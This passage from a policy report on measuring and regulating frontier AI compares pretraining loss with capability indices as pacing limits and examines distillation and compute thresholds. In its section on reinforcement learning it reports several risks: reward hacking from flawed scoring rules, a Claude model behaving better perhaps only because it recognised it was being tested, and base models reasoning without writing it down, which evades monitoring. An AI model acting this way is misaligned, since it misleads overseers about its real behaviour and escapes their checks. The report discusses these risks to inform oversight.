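where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The statistical fit finds the values of C, D and s that best match all the known results together, so a model needs scores on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*.

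Kaplan published a reply to Pachocki twelve days later, comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and most of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

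Like compute, loss is poor at ranking models of similar capability and more useful for detecting a large jump. Between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose from 149 to 176.4.

Even the large jumps do not translate into capability at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures, including the ECI, sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer estimates that the rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. Meanwhile, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from post-training.

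Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. But METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI, as 机器之心 reports.

Researchers disagree about what caused the change in loss. One possibility is that AI had started to speed up pretraining research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, would first consider a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that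 the whole pattern is an artifact, but notes that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, which could hide some of the improvement in the early years.

Whatever the cause, the change makes limits hard to plan. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit 0.05 below its current loss, but at the new rate it would take less than four months.

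### Gaming, and the push toward reinforcement learning

A company can raise its model's measured loss without making the product worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler options, such as changing how training winds down or adding other objectives alongside next-token prediction. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by making these changes. Some of them also have innocent explanations, so an auditor would struggle to say when they become evasion. DeepSeek, for example, adopted two-token prediction for efficiency.

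Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, support a loss limit anyway. They think people would notice obvious cheating and could then improve the standard, and that a third party could easily build a shared test set. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but these figures can't currently be compared because the companies measured them on different data.

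Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit kept them from using. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended or one company broke it, and a thief could use the stolen methods immediately. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They also think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

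Kaplan objects mainly on safety grounds. If pretraining were capped, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers riskier than pretraining. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed scoring rule in even one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. Kaplan offers early evidence from four Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated audits for misaligned behavior, scores improved with each increase in model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). But the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

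OpenAI, by contrast, is concerned that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that this is happening but replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining. He considers capping only pretraining the greater risk. Both risks are poorly measured, and the audit scores of four models do little to show which is greater.

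### Several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores from after all training ends. He would also track whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work people still oversee. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI does, how the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute.

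The ECI would cover the reinforcement learning that loss misses, but a score depends on how much inference the tester allows. On AIME, o1 scored 74% when OpenAI took one answer and 93% when it chose among 1,000, with identical training. Kaplan's comparison used the best internal settings for Claude models and public settings for OpenAI's, so the three-point lead of Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index may be due more to the settings than to the models. A limit based on the ECI would have to specify an inference budget, and a user with more money could exceed that budget.

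A model's score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's index but 164 on Epoch AI's public one. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the public index with 166 and reaches 170 on mathematics, but scores 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need the separate scores for each skill. The units also depend partly on the statistical model. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares them to IQ points, because a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. It adds that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the apparent acceleration of 2024 may partly reflect which tests existed.

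Kaplan argues that the ECI is harder to game than loss because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Heim and Koessler's doubts about benchmark scores apply here too, so it matters a lot who does the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company and can examine models before release. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after each new frontier model finishes training, so that the evaluators could test it before the company uses it for AI research.

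## Distillation and counting compute across models or developers

A model's training FLOP count doesn't account for abilities that came from another model's training run. This happens in distillation, when a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Testing the finished model shows what it can do, wherever the ability came from.

### Two ways to imitate a teacher

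The original method copies the teacher's probabilities. Both models read the same text, and at each position the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". In ordinary pretraining, the student learns only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. The developer needs the teacher's full probabilities, which in practice usually means owning the teacher or having a copy of its parameters.

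The other method needs only text. The developer collects questions, has the teacher write answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest, as if people had written them. Anyone who can use the teacher through a website or a programming interface can do this. Most of the recent dispute is about this second method, although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that only the first is strictly distillation.

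Developers also use synthetic data, which is data produced by a model, without training a student to copy a teacher's answers. For example, they use models to grade and filter web pages or to create practice tasks. In their Epoch AI essay, Somala, Ho and Krier describe how Kimi K2's developer used models to generate training environments, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules. K2 could then learn from its own attempts at those tasks. The compute used to create such environments can matter a great deal, but it does not limit the student's capability the way a teacher's answers tend to.

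### The DeepSeek-R1 experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, describes the best-documented test of the text method. DeepSeek assembled 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which an intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers and the team kept only correct ones. The rest covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The team then fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on these samples without using reinforcement learning.

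DeepSeek also trained one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to test whether a student could have done as well without a teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

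Distillation won easily, and it was also very cheap. The samples add up to about 4.3 billion tokens, so for a student with 32 billion parameters the standard formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

for each pass through the data. The team made two or three passes, for a total of 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A single A100 at full speed could do that in about three months. The reinforcement learning run probably took more. It used 512 answers per step, and if those averaged 5,000 tokens, writing them and learning from them would have taken about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

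However, the student's pretraining had already used a lot of compute. Alibaba reports 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 family, which would put the base model's pretraining at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1. The teacher and student had therefore used similar amounts of compute, and the fine-tuning added less than 0.1% to the student's total.

What distillation replaced so cheaply was the teacher's reasoning training. DeepSeek reports 147,000 chip-hours for that, including an earlier version of R1 and the creation of the fine-tuning data. At the speed its chips reached when pretraining DeepSeek-V3, this comes to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, at least 70 times what the student's fine-tuning took. (It is also only 5.5% of the pretraining compute, well below the one-fifth that Epoch AI had estimated for the earlier version alone.)

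The gains were narrower than the AIME scores suggest. More than 90% of the tokens in the fine-tuning set were about mathematics or code. The smallest student scored higher than GPT-4o on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%) but lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%).

### Saving compute or moving it

Whether distillation saves any compute depends on who paid for the teacher and how often they use it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using the probability method. Leaving out their corrections for small models, the full cost is

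total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term is the student's own training. The second is the cost of having the teacher make predictions for every token the student reads, and the third is the cost of training the teacher. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, the second term alone is more than three times the first.

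When Busbridge and colleagues counted all three terms for a single student, training the small model directly always gave a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation did better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training matched it.

Training a teacher model to make a single student saves no compute, but the student's total leaves out the compute used on the teacher. For a student of under 3 billion parameters and a compute budget of around 10^21 FLOP, the best split between the two puts most of the compute into the teacher. A regulator who looked only at the student's training run would miss most of the compute used.

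Beyond some point, a stronger teacher also produces a worse student, because the student can no longer match its predictions. The teacher's size affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. These results concern pretraining loss, so they don't directly apply to DeepSeek's fine-tuning on written answers. But the R1 students do fit the favorable case, since DeepSeek had already built the teacher for its own use and trained six students on one set of samples.

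### How much it helps developers who are behind

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) cite one set of distilled models that matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and another model that used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. They estimate a saving of up to about tenfold, based partly on the fact that students can be ten times smaller than their teachers, which is only weak evidence about compute.

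In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The saving can be enormous on a particular benchmark, but it looks more like several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and Epoch AI describes the evidence for this as patchy. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Small distilled models also tend to lose factual knowledge, and a developer still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

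The data needed for distillation is easy to get by the standards of pretraining. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

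Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens this way, assuming about 10,000 per exchange. That is more than 20 times as many as in the R1 fine-tuning set. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of that set. Anthropic, which favors export controls on chips, argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Its figures show how much text the companies took, but not how much their models improved.

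Trailing developers stay fairly close to the leaders. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best models with downloadable parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Distillation may be part of the reason, but so may copied research ideas and the companies' own inventions. Epoch AI's essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the gap in capability has stayed steady because the gap in compute has not changed much.

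### Catching the teacher

Defenders of thresholds can reply, as they do about efficiency gains in general, that the largest developers should reach new capabilities first, because someone has to build a strong teacher model before anyone can copy it. Judging by the gaps on Epoch AI's index, a threshold that covers the teacher might give regulators four to seven months of lead time.

Counting compute across models works less well when the teacher belongs to another company. Suppose an American developer trains a teacher above the threshold, tests it and adds safeguards, and a company elsewhere then fine-tunes a student on its answers. The second company's run may be far below any threshold, so the teacher's legal duties would not apply to the student, even though the student gains capability from the teacher. Anthropic warns that such students are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.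 The teacher may also be below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so California's law might cover neither the teacher nor the student.

A single company can produce a similar result on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher model that a developer trains above the threshold, never sells, and uses only to make student models below the threshold. Whether this works depends on whether regulators check models that stay inside the company. California's transparency reports are due only on release, so they would not cover a teacher that the company never releases.

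### Counting more of the compute

One remedy is to add the missing compute to the student's total. The definitions in California's SB 53 and New York's final RAISE Act count post-training but do not mention teachers, synthetic data or reward models. The EU's recital does mention synthetic data, and its list of what counts begins with "such as", so a regulator might try to stretch it to cover a teacher's training. But Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the AI Act does not address the reuse of models.

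The 32-billion-parameter student shows how little some of these choices matter.

| What the count includes | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | about 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Base model and fine-tuning | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The above, plus writing the samples | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The above, plus all of the teacher's training | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create its fine-tuning data, which is at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at the speed of its pretraining run, too little to change the rounded total. Synthetic data can add more compute for other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, and calls that an extreme example. Even a 25% correction is small next to the several-fold reduction in compute that distillation may bring.

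Reward models pose the same problem. Somala, Ho and Krier note that developers may generate millions of responses to build one, and that OpenAI researchers gave reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But training a reward model can take little compute. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, so one pass through the data took at most about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. If so, Claude served as a reward model on computers that Anthropic was paying for.

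Only the teacher's own training uses enough compute to matter, but adding it to a student's total creates new errors. If a teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, every student would exceed the European threshold, including a 1.5-billion-parameter model that fails at most things the teacher can do. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this, but then a company could lower each student's total by making more of them. A developer that used another company's teacher usually could not calculate the total, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

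Pistillo and Villalobos propose two alternative rules that don't require adding up compute. Under the first, a student model would face the same duties as its teacher if the teacher is above the compute threshold. Under the second, the threshold would be about ten times lower for any distilled model. The first rule would cover students of an undisclosed teacher, provided that regulators knew the teacher existed. It would also cover a university group that fine-tunes a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a model above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos expect little burden because few organizations had trained models even at 10^24 FLOP, but they concede that distillation is cheap enough for many more to use. A team of six built Microsoft's Orca, one of their examples.

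The second rule would put the 32-billion-parameter student above a European threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but a much smaller student would still fall below it. The rule also requires knowing whether a developer used distillation, which is hard to define because almost any model trained on the open web now learns a little from other models' output. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic data in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but found that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

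### Regulating the developer

The other remedy is to regulate the company that develops frontier AI instead of tracing compute from model to model. Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball argued for this in 2025, with a trigger such as the company's research spending or total compute. Somala, Ho and Krier list the same option because it avoids disputes about which kinds of compute count. One total would cover a company's student models, reward models, failed experiments and teacher models, including any teacher it never released.

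Such a rule would miss capable developers with small budgets. MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI, so a trigger meant for companies of Anthropic's size could easily leave them out. The rule could also wrongly cover a company that spends billions on self-driving cars or ranking advertisements, unless the law defined AI research narrowly. Another drawback is that a company's total compute rises when it serves more customers, even if its models stay the same. And a regulator would still have to work out which of a company's models to test first.

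California's heaviest duties and Anthropic's proposal both require a developer to meet a company test as well as a FLOP threshold, so the company test can only reduce the number of developers covered. To cover a large developer whose best models are all below the threshold, a law would have to apply when either test is met.

Neither remedy does much about a small company that distills another company's model. The teacher's owner is better placed to detect this. Anthropic says it now looks for the repetitive, coordinated questions typical of distillation, shares its findings with other developers, and has tightened checks on the types of account distillers most often exploited. A developer that releases its model's parameters can't monitor for distillation this way, because anyone can download the model and question it in private.
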